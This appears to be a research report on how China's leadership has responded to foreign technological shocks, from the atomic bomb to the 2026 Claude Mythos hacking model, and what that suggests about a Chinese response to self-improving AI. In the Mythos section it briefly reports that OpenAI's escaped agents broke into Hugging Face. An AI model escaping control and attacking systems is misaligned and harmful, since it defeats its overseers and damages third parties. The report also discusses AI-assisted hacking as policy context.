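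China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, nearly ten years after deciding to build one. In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), John Lewis and Xue Litai estimate that the programme had cost 10.7 billion yuan by then, about as much as two years of the country's defence budget in the late 1950s.

China's bomb programme is the strongest precedent for the mobilisation forecast. Beijing gave up a great deal for it and kept going after its main supplier left. But the programme was a response to years of threats, not to one sudden event. Mao also didn't need to be first. The United States had had the bomb for nearly two decades when China tested its own in 1964, yet China's much smaller arsenal still made it more dangerous to threaten China with nuclear weapons.

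### One speech, two responses

President Reagan announced in March 1983 that the United States would try to build a defence against nuclear missiles, partly in space. Critics called the project Star Wars. A working defence could have made Soviet missiles useless, so one might expect the Soviet Union to have responded as it did to the bombing of Hiroshima.

Soviet scientists, led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, advised that the planned US missile defense system would probably not work, and that even if it did, decoys and extra warheads would defeat it at a fraction of the cost. The government approved a large package of research on space weapons in 1985, but the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig found in Soviet records that much of it consisted of projects that design bureaus already wanted. In 1987 the Soviet Union launched a test platform for a space laser, but it failed to reach orbit.

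Mikhail Gorbachev also tried to bargain, offering deep cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986 if the United States would confine Star Wars, its missile defense program, to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. Gorbachev later dropped this condition for medium-range missiles, and the two countries agreed in 1987 to destroy them. The Soviet Union, the weaker side, had sought limits, as Beijing would under the control forecast, but could not get them on missile defense, the technology it feared most.

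China reacted to the same speech three years later. On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists, veterans of the nuclear and satellite programmes, wrote to Deng Xiaoping. They cited Star Wars and Eureka, a European research programme, and warned that China would fall behind in high technology. Deng approved their proposal within two days and called for a quick decision. The proposal became the 863 Programme, named after the year and month of the letter.

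Deng decided quickly but committed few resources. The government approved 10 billion yuan over 15 years for seven fields, including biotechnology, lasers, space and computing, with an emphasis on civilian uses. China built no missile shield, and Deng continued cutting a million men from the army so that the economy could grow. The programme still existed in 2016, when the science ministry announced at a press conference that a new national scheme would absorb it (translated in CSET's *Launch and Implementation of the National Key R&D Program*).

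### The Gulf War and the Belgrade bombing

In early 1991 the United States and its allies defeated Iraq, whose large army had many weapons like China's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Many Chinese analysts had expected a long fight, and they concluded that precision weapons, sensors and fast communications had made much of China's force obsolete.

In January 1993 China's leadership ordered the armed forces to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. China bought fighter aircraft and, later, warships and submarines from Russia, but inflation offset much of the increase in the defence budget until the later 1990s. The army resisted losing its dominance over the navy and air force, and Xi did not replace the army-led military regions with joint commands until 2016. The ground forces' position resembled a policy monopoly, because changing who was in charge took 25 years and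 a very powerful leader, even though nearly everyone agreed that the Gulf War mattered.

The 1999 bombing in Belgrade was more of a political shock than a technological one. On 7 May, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy with precision-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government blamed an outdated map. Few people in China believed that such accurate weapons could hit an embassy by mistake, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings.

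Tai Ming Cheung, a scholar of China's defence industry, traces a secret weapons programme called the 995 Project, named after May 1999, to the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade that month. The leadership gave more money and a higher priority to weapons that might deter or disable American forces in a war over Taiwan, though some of this work was already under way. The official defence budget rose by 17.7% in 2001. The bombing was not the only cause, since tension over Taiwan had also increased in the summer of 1999.

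Chinese leaders and scholars argued that summer about whether the country should stop putting economic development first. They decided to keep it first, though an angry and frightened leadership also expanded its weapons programmes. In November, six months after the bombing, Beijing signed the trade agreement with Washington that cleared the way for China to join the World Trade Organization.

### How much AlphaGo had to do with the 2017 plan

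AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016 and China's best player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. The State Council published its national AI plan in July 2017. *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory*, an opinion column in the South China Morning Post, notes that the plan came two months after Ke's defeat and suggests that the prospect of losing to the Americans frightened Beijing.

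Ke's defeat came too late to have prompted the plan. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, said at a briefing that a group of senior scientists, including Xu Kuangdi, proposed a major AI programme in July 2016 and that the leadership quickly agreed (State Council Information Office, 2017). According to Li, hundreds of experts took part in the research and drafting, and the Politburo Standing Committee reviewed the result. Most of this work must have been complete by the time of Ke's match.

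The match against Lee is a better candidate, because the scientists made their proposal four months after it. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) calls it a turning point and cites two professors who had advised on the plan and described AlphaGo as a "Sputnik moment". Quartz reports much the same, but both rely on one *New York Times* article from July 2017, which did not name the professors, so this is a single piece of testimony. Li did not mention AlphaGo at the briefing, although a Chinese official would have had little reason to credit a foreign company.

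Chinese officials were planning for AI before the 2017 document. Ding notes that the government's Internet Plus initiative of 2015 was closely linked to AI. China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth* (2016) reports a joint plan by four agencies in May 2016, about ten weeks after AlphaGo's match in Seoul. Four agencies would be unlikely to write and agree on a plan from nothing in ten weeks, so they had probably begun before AlphaGo won. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020) summarises a paper by Chinese scientists, many of whom had worked on the 2017 plan, and gives the plan's dates as 2015 to 2030. Work may have begun in 2015, or that may only have been a convenient year to count from.

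AlphaGo gave people who already wanted an AI policy a better argument. A policy proposal in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review* opened with Lee Sedol's defeat in 2016, then turned to Internet Plus and the Made in China 2025 industrial plan, both of which already included AI. This is close to Kingdon's description of how an event helps a solution that already exists.

American policy influenced Chinese thinking as well. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI and finds little interest in the subject before 2015. Interest grew after the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy of late 2014, which Chinese analysts saw as a plan to widen America's lead through AI. It grew again after AlphaGo and two White House reports on AI in 2016. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University warned that year that a country which fell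 behind in this kind of technology might never catch up, because a war might not leave it time to do so. Some Chinese officers were worried about falling behind permanently long before self-improving AI became a practical concern.

Bureaucratic interests also shaped the plan. *Beijing's AI Strategy* (Laskai) describes it as partly an attempt by the science ministry to win back authority over high technology from other agencies and the academies. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) likewise presents the ministry as in decline and using AI to stay relevant. Creemers argues that, unlike the Moon programme, which had one simple goal, the plan was a long wish list with little detail on how to achieve it, and that some passages were included to placate rival agencies.

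The government added AI to a list of 15 "megaprojects" in February 2017, and the new plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan in output for the core AI industry by 2030. At the briefing, Li said that the state would handle the most important and forward-looking research and leave the rest to companies. He also told reporters that experts around the world did not generally expect AI to come close to the human level until about 2050. If the government believed this, it had no reason to sacrifice other priorities for speed.

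AlphaGo probably sped up China's AI plan and helped it reach the Politburo Standing Committee, but the plan would very likely have come anyway. AlphaGo's example is therefore weak evidence that a single American breakthrough can change Beijing's priorities.

### Chip controls, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The American chip controls of October 2022, which also covered much of the equipment for making chips, did less damage at first than Chinese leaders had feared. Singer and Sheehan explain that Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

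Beijing's most expensive response to any of the AI-related shocks took 19 months. In May 2024 it set up the third round of a national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The fund dated from 2014, so Beijing was again building on an existing plan. The new round was meant to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, which had worried leaders for years, rather than to build the best AI model. Beijing also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and barred the American company Micron from supplying important infrastructure.

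OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days after protests against COVID lockdowns had spread across Chinese cities. The leadership was about to abandon its pandemic policy and was also dealing with a failing property market, both more urgent problems than a foreign chatbot.

The cyberspace regulator, the agency best prepared to act, issued the first major official response in April 2023, a set of draft rules. According to Singer and Sheehan, its March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms had created a registry and given officials experience of dealing with AI companies. Rules on deepfakes had taken effect in January 2023. Regulators could adapt this earlier work to chatbots within months, but no agency had a plan ready for building a rival to ChatGPT, and AI Plus did not appear until August 2025.

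Kingdon's theory explains this order well. A shock does not determine which solution a government chooses, and the agency with a solution ready acts first. If an American lab announced self-improving AI tomorrow, China's regulators would again have a registry, a safety framework and guidelines for agents ready. A mobilisation would also require a plan prepared in advance.

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was a Chinese success that seems to have surprised China's own leaders. State-owned companies and local governments hurried to install it. Doctors used it to help plan treatment, and officials used it in searches for missing people. Singer and Sheehan compare this rush with the one that followed China's 2017 AI plan, when the same kinds of organisation bought AI to show that they were advancing the leadership's priorities.

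Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups still fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier. The authorities told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, in case they gave away sensitive information. Beijing responded to DeepSeek's success by spreading the technology and guarding its developers, but there is no public sign that it diverted its rivals' chips to DeepSeek.

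### What separates crash programmes from slow ones

The table compares the cases. "Time to act" is the time from the shock to the first major decision, though some governments took much larger steps later.

| Shock and government | What leaders believed | Time to act | What they committed | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 (Soviet Union) | The US could now coerce them | 2 weeks | At least 330,000 workers by 1950 | Faster recovery from the war |
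| Sputnik, 1957 (US) | The public was alarmed, the president was not | 4 months; 3½ years for the Moon goal | About $25 billion for Apollo | Little |
| Nuclear threats, to 1955 (China) | Others would bully a China without the bomb | No single starting point | 10.7 billion yuan by 1964 | Scarce money and experts during a famine |
| Star Wars, 1983 (Soviet Union) | Cheap countermeasures would work | 2 years | Many projects it already had | Little |
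| Star Wars, 1983 (China) | China would fall behind in high technology | 3 years, then 2 days | 10 billion yuan over 15 years | Little |
| Gulf War, 1991 (China) | Much of the army was obsolete | 2 years; 25 for joint commands | Small real increases at first | Little until the later 1990s |
| Embassy bombing, 1999 (China) | The US might use force against China | Months | Faster weapons programmes | Some money, but not trade or growth |
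| AlphaGo, 2016 (China) | AI was an opportunity for decades ahead | 4 months to a proposal, 16 to a plan | A megaproject and local funds | Nothing obvious |
| Chip controls, 2022 (China) | Dependence on US chips was dangerous | 19 months | 344 billion yuan | Some foreign trade |
| ChatGPT, 2022 (China) | China was behind, and chatbots could say anything | 5 months | Rules first, money later | Some political control |
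| DeepSeek, 2025 (China) | China had caught up | Weeks | Wide use by state bodies | Little |

A quick decision is weak evidence of a crash programme. Deng approved a modest research fund in two days, while Mao's far larger effort began gradually. An announcement from Beijing within a week of an AI breakthrough would therefore be less informative than the size of the budget and which other projects lost funding to it.

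The two programmes that demanded the greatest sacrifices, Stalin's and Mao's, were responses to a weapon that could destroy the country and had no inexpensive countermeasure. Soviet leaders in the 1980s also faced a threat to their nuclear deterrent, but their scientists offered them an inexpensive countermeasure in the form of decoys. In AI, China has also had a less expensive option, which is to follow American labs and copy them. Leaders who think this still works have little reason to do anything more drastic.

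It also helped that officials knew what success would look like, such as a bomb exploding or an astronaut landing on the Moon. They could work backwards from that goal to the uranium or rockets they needed. Leading the world in AI is too vague a goal to plan from in this way. Self-improving AI might supply a clearer one, such as building a system that does all the work of a research lab, but only if leaders knew that someone had built such a system.

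Eleven cases are too few to prove any of this, and they are all famous. Governments have surely ignored other shocks that nobody now remembers, so they probably react less often than they did in these cases. Stalin and Mao could also impose hardship that Xi might not want to risk, although China is now much richer and could pay for a very large project without anyone going hungry.

Since Mao's death, Beijing has come closest to mobilisation in its response to the 1999 US bombing of its embassy in Belgrade. If it responded to an AI breakthrough in the same way, it would spend heavily on a protected frontier AI project, probably in secret and building on work already under way, and would keep AI Plus, its programme for spreading AI through the economy.

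## What Beijing did after Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company offered it only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos and to Fable, a related model for the general public. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Washington later lifted the controls on Fable, but in early July only "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos.

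Claude Mythos has come closer than any other event to a real test of the three forecasts. An American lab had made a clear advance, Chinese organisations could not get the model, and Washington was treating it as a strategic asset. The table lists the main events in China from that April on, separating what the authorities did from what people said and what newspapers reported.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of evidence |
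|---|---|---|
| April | State planners order Meta to give up the Chinese-founded start-up Manus | Official act |
| May | Legal experts propose keeping the most sensitive models inside China | Advice |
| June | New rules tighten control of overseas deals | Official act |
| June | The founder of the security company 360 calls for a Chinese Mythos | Statement by a businessman |
| June and July | Officials discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models | Press report from unnamed sources |
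| By mid-July | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | Company's act, with no visible official objection |
| 13 September | The state security minister names Mythos as a danger | Minister's statement |
| 16 October | Two ministries propose export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft, with a duty to register already in force |

### Alarm among security companies and scholars

Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, gave the most dramatic warning. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in late June he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China must not leave in American hands alone. Zhou's company sells security software to the Chinese government, so he had a commercial reason to sound alarmed. But two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were also deeply worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China.

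*Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes security companies and elite state universities already building autonomous AI agents and training specialists to counter attacks by AI. *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reports that by the end of June a new Chinese model rivalled Mythos at spotting vulnerabilities. Spotting vulnerabilities is only part of what made Mythos alarming, because an attacker must also turn a flaw into a working break-in.

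Some scholars and commentators reached the opposite conclusion from Zhou and argued for openness. After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform's staff investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Straits Times reports that they had found the more tightly restricted American models less useful for this. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026) uses the episode to argue that closed models aren't inherently safer.

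Cai Cuihong, a scholar of American policy at Fudan University, was more cautious about what pressure from Washington would achieve. In Guancha.cn's August interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai said that such pressure could push Chinese AI forward, but not automatically. It would first raise costs, then encourage Chinese substitutes, and might produce a leap in capability only after a long time. Cai thought Washington should be more afraid that the race to catch up with closed American models would become a contest over whose open models the world used.

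These people wanted a Chinese hacking model, better-trained defenders or wider use of open models. Existing companies and universities could supply all of these without Beijing changing its national priorities.

### Plans to keep the best models at home

In early July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent the past month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other companies about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Officials from the state planning commission also took part. Two sources said the limits might cover open models as well as closed ones. One source said officials had discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups.

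The scope was still undecided, and the limits might have applied only to future models. The harshest ideas came from a single source, but they resembled advice that Chinese legal experts had given publicly in May, at a discussion summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The experts proposed requiring only a notice for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced technology. Developers of the most sensitive frontier models would have to withhold them from the public or keep them inside China.

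Beijing had begun to guard Chinese AI before Mythos was publicly known. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine *South Reviews*, recounts the case of Manus, which made a popular AI agent and moved its headquarters to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy the company for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and the order to undo the deal came in April. Manus gave up the sale in August. The investigation can't have been a response to Mythos, though alarm over Mythos may have made officials less willing to compromise.

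Then Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), more than any other open model in the world. In August, about a month after officials had reportedly discussed restricting such models, the party newspaper *Global Times* published *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a long article that celebrated K3's open release as a sign of China's strength.

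Officials may have decided that openness was worth the risk, or thought K3 wasn't dangerous enough to stop. Moonshot acknowledges in its technical report, which Cai cites, that K3 is weaker overall than the best closed American models. Perhaps nobody in government had tested K3's hacking ability before the release.

### The security minister's essay

On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a signed article in the cyberspace regulator's journal. Stan (2026) reports in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in both Chinese and English. Chen saw them as a sign that AI was making it much faster to find software flaws and write malicious code, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk.

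*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also said nothing about China's own hacking. He listed six dangers, and the first was political. "Hostile forces", he wrote, could use AI to spread rumours cheaply and in bulk, "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". Hacking came second, and the rest of the list included espionage, American technology controls and the effect of AI on war. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, notes that Chen did not mention human extinction.

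When he turned to remedies, Chen criticised "closed-source ecosystems" along with foreign export controls, and called AI an "international public good". This was surprising from a spy chief, who might be expected to want China's best models tightly guarded. He may have been writing partly for developing countries, which Beijing hopes will adopt Chinese models.

The article is good evidence that concern about Mythos had reached ministerial level within five months, but it came with no budget or order, so it does little to show that priorities had changed. It may also have been timed partly for the regulator's annual cybersecurity week, which opened the next day.

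### The October export controls

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said it wanted, among other things, to prevent the misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves.

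The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code, models trained on what the state classes as "core data", and high-performing agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Companies would need a licence to export tools that use AI to find software flaws.

They would also need one for the core technology of the largest general models. Rong explains that this rule would apply to any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. The rules cover selling the technology, licensing it abroad or installing an unpublished model on foreign computers. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces.

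The controls do not cover technology that is already public. Kimi K3 is therefore exempt, but Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 is not, although both exceed two trillion parameters. A company that wanted to release a new model openly would need a licence but would get it automatically, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, CCTV.

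On that reading, the draft would hardly slow open releases. But officials would learn in advance which models companies meant to publish, and they could later make the licence less automatic. The draft also leaves unclear how officials would classify a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. As a large general model, it would qualify for an automatic licence, but an official who saw it mainly as a tool for writing malicious code could try to ban its export.

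The consultation ended on 15 November. The duty to register certain exports took effect immediately, on 16 October, and is so far the only binding part. Yuyuan Tantian said that within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' request for comment (*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, 2026). EconoTimes reported on 22 October that Z.ai's newest model was also available to download (*China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026).

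It's hard to tell how much of the draft is due to Mythos. The ministry called it a routine revision of a list it has changed several times since 2001, and Mythos can't explain the controls on solar cells. Rong considers the Manus affair an important cause. Officials began drafting in the first half of 2026, so they may have started before or after Anthropic's announcement. The entries on malicious code and software flaws look most like a reaction to Mythos. As with AlphaGo and the 2017 plan, an American breakthrough seems to have strengthened a policy already under way.

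### What Beijing would do with a Mythos of its own

Beijing would face a harder choice if a Chinese lab built a model as dangerous as Mythos. Tang Jie of Z.ai told Elon Musk in June that this would happen before the end of the year. In July, *China's Mythos Moment*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, described three hypothetical outcomes, using a fictional model called GLM 6.

In the first story, Z.ai publishes the model's weights within hours of announcing it. Users discover that the model can find unknown software flaws. The attacks that follow threaten Chinese companies more than American ones, which have already used Mythos to repair their systems. Beijing accepts the damage for the sake of China's influence and profits, but checks the hacking ability of every later model before its release.

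In the staged-access scenario, ministries and large state companies such as the national grid operator get the model first so they can fix security flaws in their own systems, while spies use it to look for ways into foreign systems. Officials keep evaluating the model because nobody wants to be blamed for releasing it. The public eventually gets a weakened version.

In the scenario where the state uses the model secretly, only government bodies, including the armed forces, ever get the full version. The state also helps persuade rival labs to give Z.ai some of their computing power.

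The writers disagreed about which was most likely.

| Writer | Open release | Staged access | Secret state use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

On average, they gave staged access 45%, open release about a third and secret use a little under a quarter. Jordan argued that the benefits of openness are spread thinly, while the harm would fall on a security apparatus that doesn't want ordinary people to have such tools. Aqib gave open release a better chance after seeing Moonshot launch K3 without any fuss, and noted that the government did not seem to check new models for dangerous hacking or biology skills. Lily doubted that the party would take over, because private companies had done so well without it. She also pointed out that everyone expert enough to brief the leadership has a stake in the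 industry.

Irene thought a secret Chinese model was more likely than people assume. China hid its nuclear programme in its early years, and under Mao it built industrial cities in remote regions to hide them from American and Soviet observers, though a model is easier to hide than a mine. The difficulty would be finding staff, since China has few star researchers and many of them have overseas ties that would worry the security services.

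The events of October fit Aqib's forecast best, because registration came with quick approvals and no public sign that ministries got the models first. But this is only weak evidence, because all four were trying to predict what officials would decide once they believed a model was as dangerous as Mythos, and officials may not have believed that about any model Chinese labs had published by then.

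Only the third story includes anything like mobilisation, and only because rival labs give up computing power. A government could keep a hacking model secret and use it without speeding up work on a better one.

### How the three forecasts did

The mobilisation forecast was the least accurate. Beijing has not publicly pooled chips or researchers since April, and the AI companies still look like competitors. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and Rong writes that Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. There is some support for the forecast, since a government preparing for a race would also start by keeping its technology and staff at home. But Beijing was doing this before Mythos, and it would also make sense if the government only wanted to protect a valuable industry.

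The continuity forecast was the most accurate. Chinese labs went on publishing models and selling access abroad, and in November the state planners were still talking about mines and factories. The new controls fit it less well, especially given the cycle Singer and Sheehan describe, in which Beijing loosens its rules when it feels behind. Mythos put China behind, but Beijing tightened its rules on exports and foreign deals. Leaders may not have felt behind, since Chinese models were catching up. Or the cycle may apply only to rules that hold back companies at home, which the new controls mostly don't.

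The forecast about control was about half right. Officials did tighten control, and in September Beijing agreed to talks with Washington and a channel for AI incidents. But the October controls govern who may take Chinese AI abroad, and do not limit how capable a model may become or how a lab may use it internally.

The forecast also assumed a fear of losing control of AI, whereas Chen worried mainly about what people would do with it, including Americans with a powerful model. That worry gives a government good reason to want an equally powerful model of its own, while a fear of losing control would give it more reason to stop its labs from building one. Xi raised that fear in Shanghai in July, but nothing in the response to Mythos shows him acting on it.

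### Why the test is imperfect

Mythos was a shock about hacking, which has familiar remedies. Companies can repair their software, and a Chinese model that finds flaws can help them. No such repair would help if an American lab's research began to speed up. Mythos's result in Anthropic's test of speeding up training code was also a sign of progress towards self-improvement, but Chen's warning was about hacking. Beijing's public response is therefore much better evidence of how it treats a dangerous foreign tool than of how it would treat a rival whose lead kept growing.

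Chinese labs also expected to catch up soon. If leaders believed Tang's forecast, they faced an American lead of about eight months. Even a leader who would mobilise against a permanent lead would have had little reason to mobilise against one that short. Continuity was likely whichever forecast about self-improvement is right, so the forecast that predicted continuity deserves only modest credit.

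American restrictions didn't cut Chinese users off completely, either. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search for software flaws automatically. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates in Hunan. Martin reports that the group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. If students could do this with an American model, Chinese officials may have felt less shut out than the ban on Mythos suggests.

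Secret measures would not appear in any of this evidence. Irene notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of China's AI computing power, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which chips are inside or how busy they are. Still, a project that took most of the country's new chips would be hard to hide, so the public record is fairly good evidence against a large diversion of resources. It provides almost no evidence about a small secret programme, because a few hundred people using an existing model to look for flaws in foreign networks would probably leave no public trace.

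Eight months is also a short time for an expensive decision. Beijing set up its largest chip fund 19 months after the American controls of 2022. On the same schedule, a comparable response to Mythos would not appear until November 2027.

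## How military uses would affect the choice

Claude Mythos alarmed Chinese officials because it could be used for hacking, not because they saw it as a step towards self-improving AI. This suggests that Beijing would treat self-improving AI as an emergency only when leaders saw how it changed the military balance. History gives this some support, since Stalin and Mao made their greatest sacrifices to build a weapon, the atomic bomb.

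But "only" is too strong, because a serious AI accident inside China would be an emergency even if the balance with the United States hadn't changed. The claim is more plausible for mobilisation, because a military threat gives leaders a reason to go faster. Whether the threat prompted them to act in time would depend on how soon faster research produced better weapons and whether officials in Beijing noticed.

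### Intelligentised warfare

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, divides its modernisation into three stages, which Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the research organisation RAND. Mechanisation means acquiring modern weapons in large numbers. Informatisation means connecting those weapons and collecting their data. Intelligentisation means using AI to manage that data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Xi set out this sequence in 2020, with the goal of a world-class military by the middle of the century.

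Most Chinese writing on military AI is about the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the damage. For example, a drone might spot a missile launcher. Software would then compare the sighting with satellite images and radio signals and suggest which unit should fire. Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles published in PLA-linked journals between January 2024 and July 2025, and found that the writers mainly wanted AI to make this process faster, larger and cheaper.

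An army can do much of this with reliable, fairly ordinary AI installed in a lot of equipment. In that respect the doctrine resembles AI Plus, and its timetable is similarly long. At a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, Xi called for wider military use of unmanned and intelligent technology to "gradually" build an intelligent military system, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). A leader who expected AI to overturn the balance of power within two years might well say "gradually" in public, even though he probably wouldn't say it in private.

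Some officers have gone much further. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article in the armed forces' newspaper, *PLA Daily*, Rong and Hu (2025) reject the idea that AGI would merely improve existing weapons. They expect its most disruptive effects to come from accelerating science and technology, and end by urging readers to prepare for an adversary's "AGI surprise strike". Hu Xiaofeng, who warned in 2016 that China might never catch up in military AI, held the rank of major general and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. An anonymous translator on LessWrong notes that the article uses the English letters "AGI", which makes the weaker meaning of "general-purpose AI" unlikely. The translator also found no visible follow-up to the article. Chinese military writers moved on to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek's models.

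A similar idea reappeared in *PLA Daily* on 3 November 2026, this time applied to combat rather than laboratories. In *智能时代如何从战争中学习战争*, Yuan Yi, Ye Xiongbing and Qin Junfei argue that the outcome of intelligentised war depends on how quickly a force improves itself. A fighter aircraft might meet an unfamiliar tactic and upload what it learned, and other aircraft would receive an update within minutes. The faster learner's lead would grow as the war went on. They want the PLA to treat slowing the enemy's improvement as an important combat task.

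This argument concerns software updates in wartime, which are very different from AI that automates research. But an officer who accepts the argument already understands how a small difference in the rate of improvement can become a large difference in power, and might take news of a self-improving American lab more seriously than an economic planner would.

### The American yardstick

Chinese military writers measure themselves mainly against the United States. Of the 140 articles examined in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, 90 mention the United States, which comes up more often than all other countries combined. An engineer at a state defence electronics company wrote in 2017 that being backward means being controlled by others. On the whole, the writers were more concerned with catching up than with overtaking. But Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the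 Central Military Commission, called intelligentisation a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, as quoted in CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*.

Chinese military researchers continue to study foreign forces. In October 2026 Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu, of China's National Defence University, published a survey of foreign military AI in *PLA Daily*, titled *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*. It opens with an American air force experiment in using AI to help commanders decide, and then covers Ukrainian, Israeli and Japanese systems.

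If the Pentagon put a much better AI into service, Chinese officers would study it closely. They would find it harder to study a private lab whose research had begun to accelerate, because there would be no exercises to watch or contracts to read. Foreign analysts have similar trouble observing China. The LessWrong translator notes that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little evidence of a state-led Chinese race to AGI, acknowledged that he could not see what was happening in the defence sector.

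### From faster research to military power

Faster AI research would affect some military activities much sooner than others. The estimates in this table are rough and depend mostly on how much new equipment each activity requires.

| Military use | When it could start to matter | What Beijing could see |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Weeks or months | Break-ins, if defenders found them |
| Intelligence analysis | Months | Almost nothing |
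| Targeting and command | Months for software, years for training and equipment | Little in peacetime, much more in a war |
| Weapons design | Years | Tests and production, but not the early designs |
| Undersea and missile defence | Several years, perhaps more than a decade | New sensors and interceptors, but not the software |

Cyber operations are the quickest route to military use, because an attacker can exploit a software flaw on the day an AI finds it. China could use this route too. Remler (2026) finds in *Red Lines* that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. But victims often discover a break-in months later, if at all, and may not be able to tell whether an AI or a skilled person was responsible.

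Better intelligence analysis would be even harder to notice. *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) describes a Chinese system in which an AI "brain" directs specialised tools to analyse satellite images. Its developers say it takes less time and needs no human intervention. If an American lab made a far better version, Beijing would learn of it only through what American forces did. If those forces kept turning up wherever Chinese ships went, Chinese officials might look for a spy or a broken code before they suspected an AI.

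Weapons design takes longer because someone has to build and test the result. An AI might propose a better drone motor in an afternoon, but an air force would still need thousands of motors that worked reliably in bad weather. China's factories would help it here, and a country that was ahead in research might still fall behind in weapons if its rival could produce them faster.

Submarine detection and missile defence matter most because they bear on nuclear weapons. To find a submarine, a navy has to pick out faint signals from ocean noise. Better software could reanalyse old recordings immediately, but covering a whole ocean would also take many sensors. A missile defence system must distinguish warheads from decoys within minutes, which is partly a software problem, but it also needs interceptors in the right places. Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran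 war* (2026), by Tye Graham, mentions PLA authors who examined how American defences could use AI to identify several incoming threats and launch interceptors from dispersed sites.

The first effects would therefore be hard to see, and China has familiar ways of responding to them, such as repairing software. The most serious effects would take longer and involve equipment that satellites or spies might spot. That would probably give Beijing some years of warning, though less if AI also sped up manufacturing. But leaders who waited for a visible military threat might start their own AI project long after China had fallen behind in research.

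### What Chinese officers wrote about the Iran war

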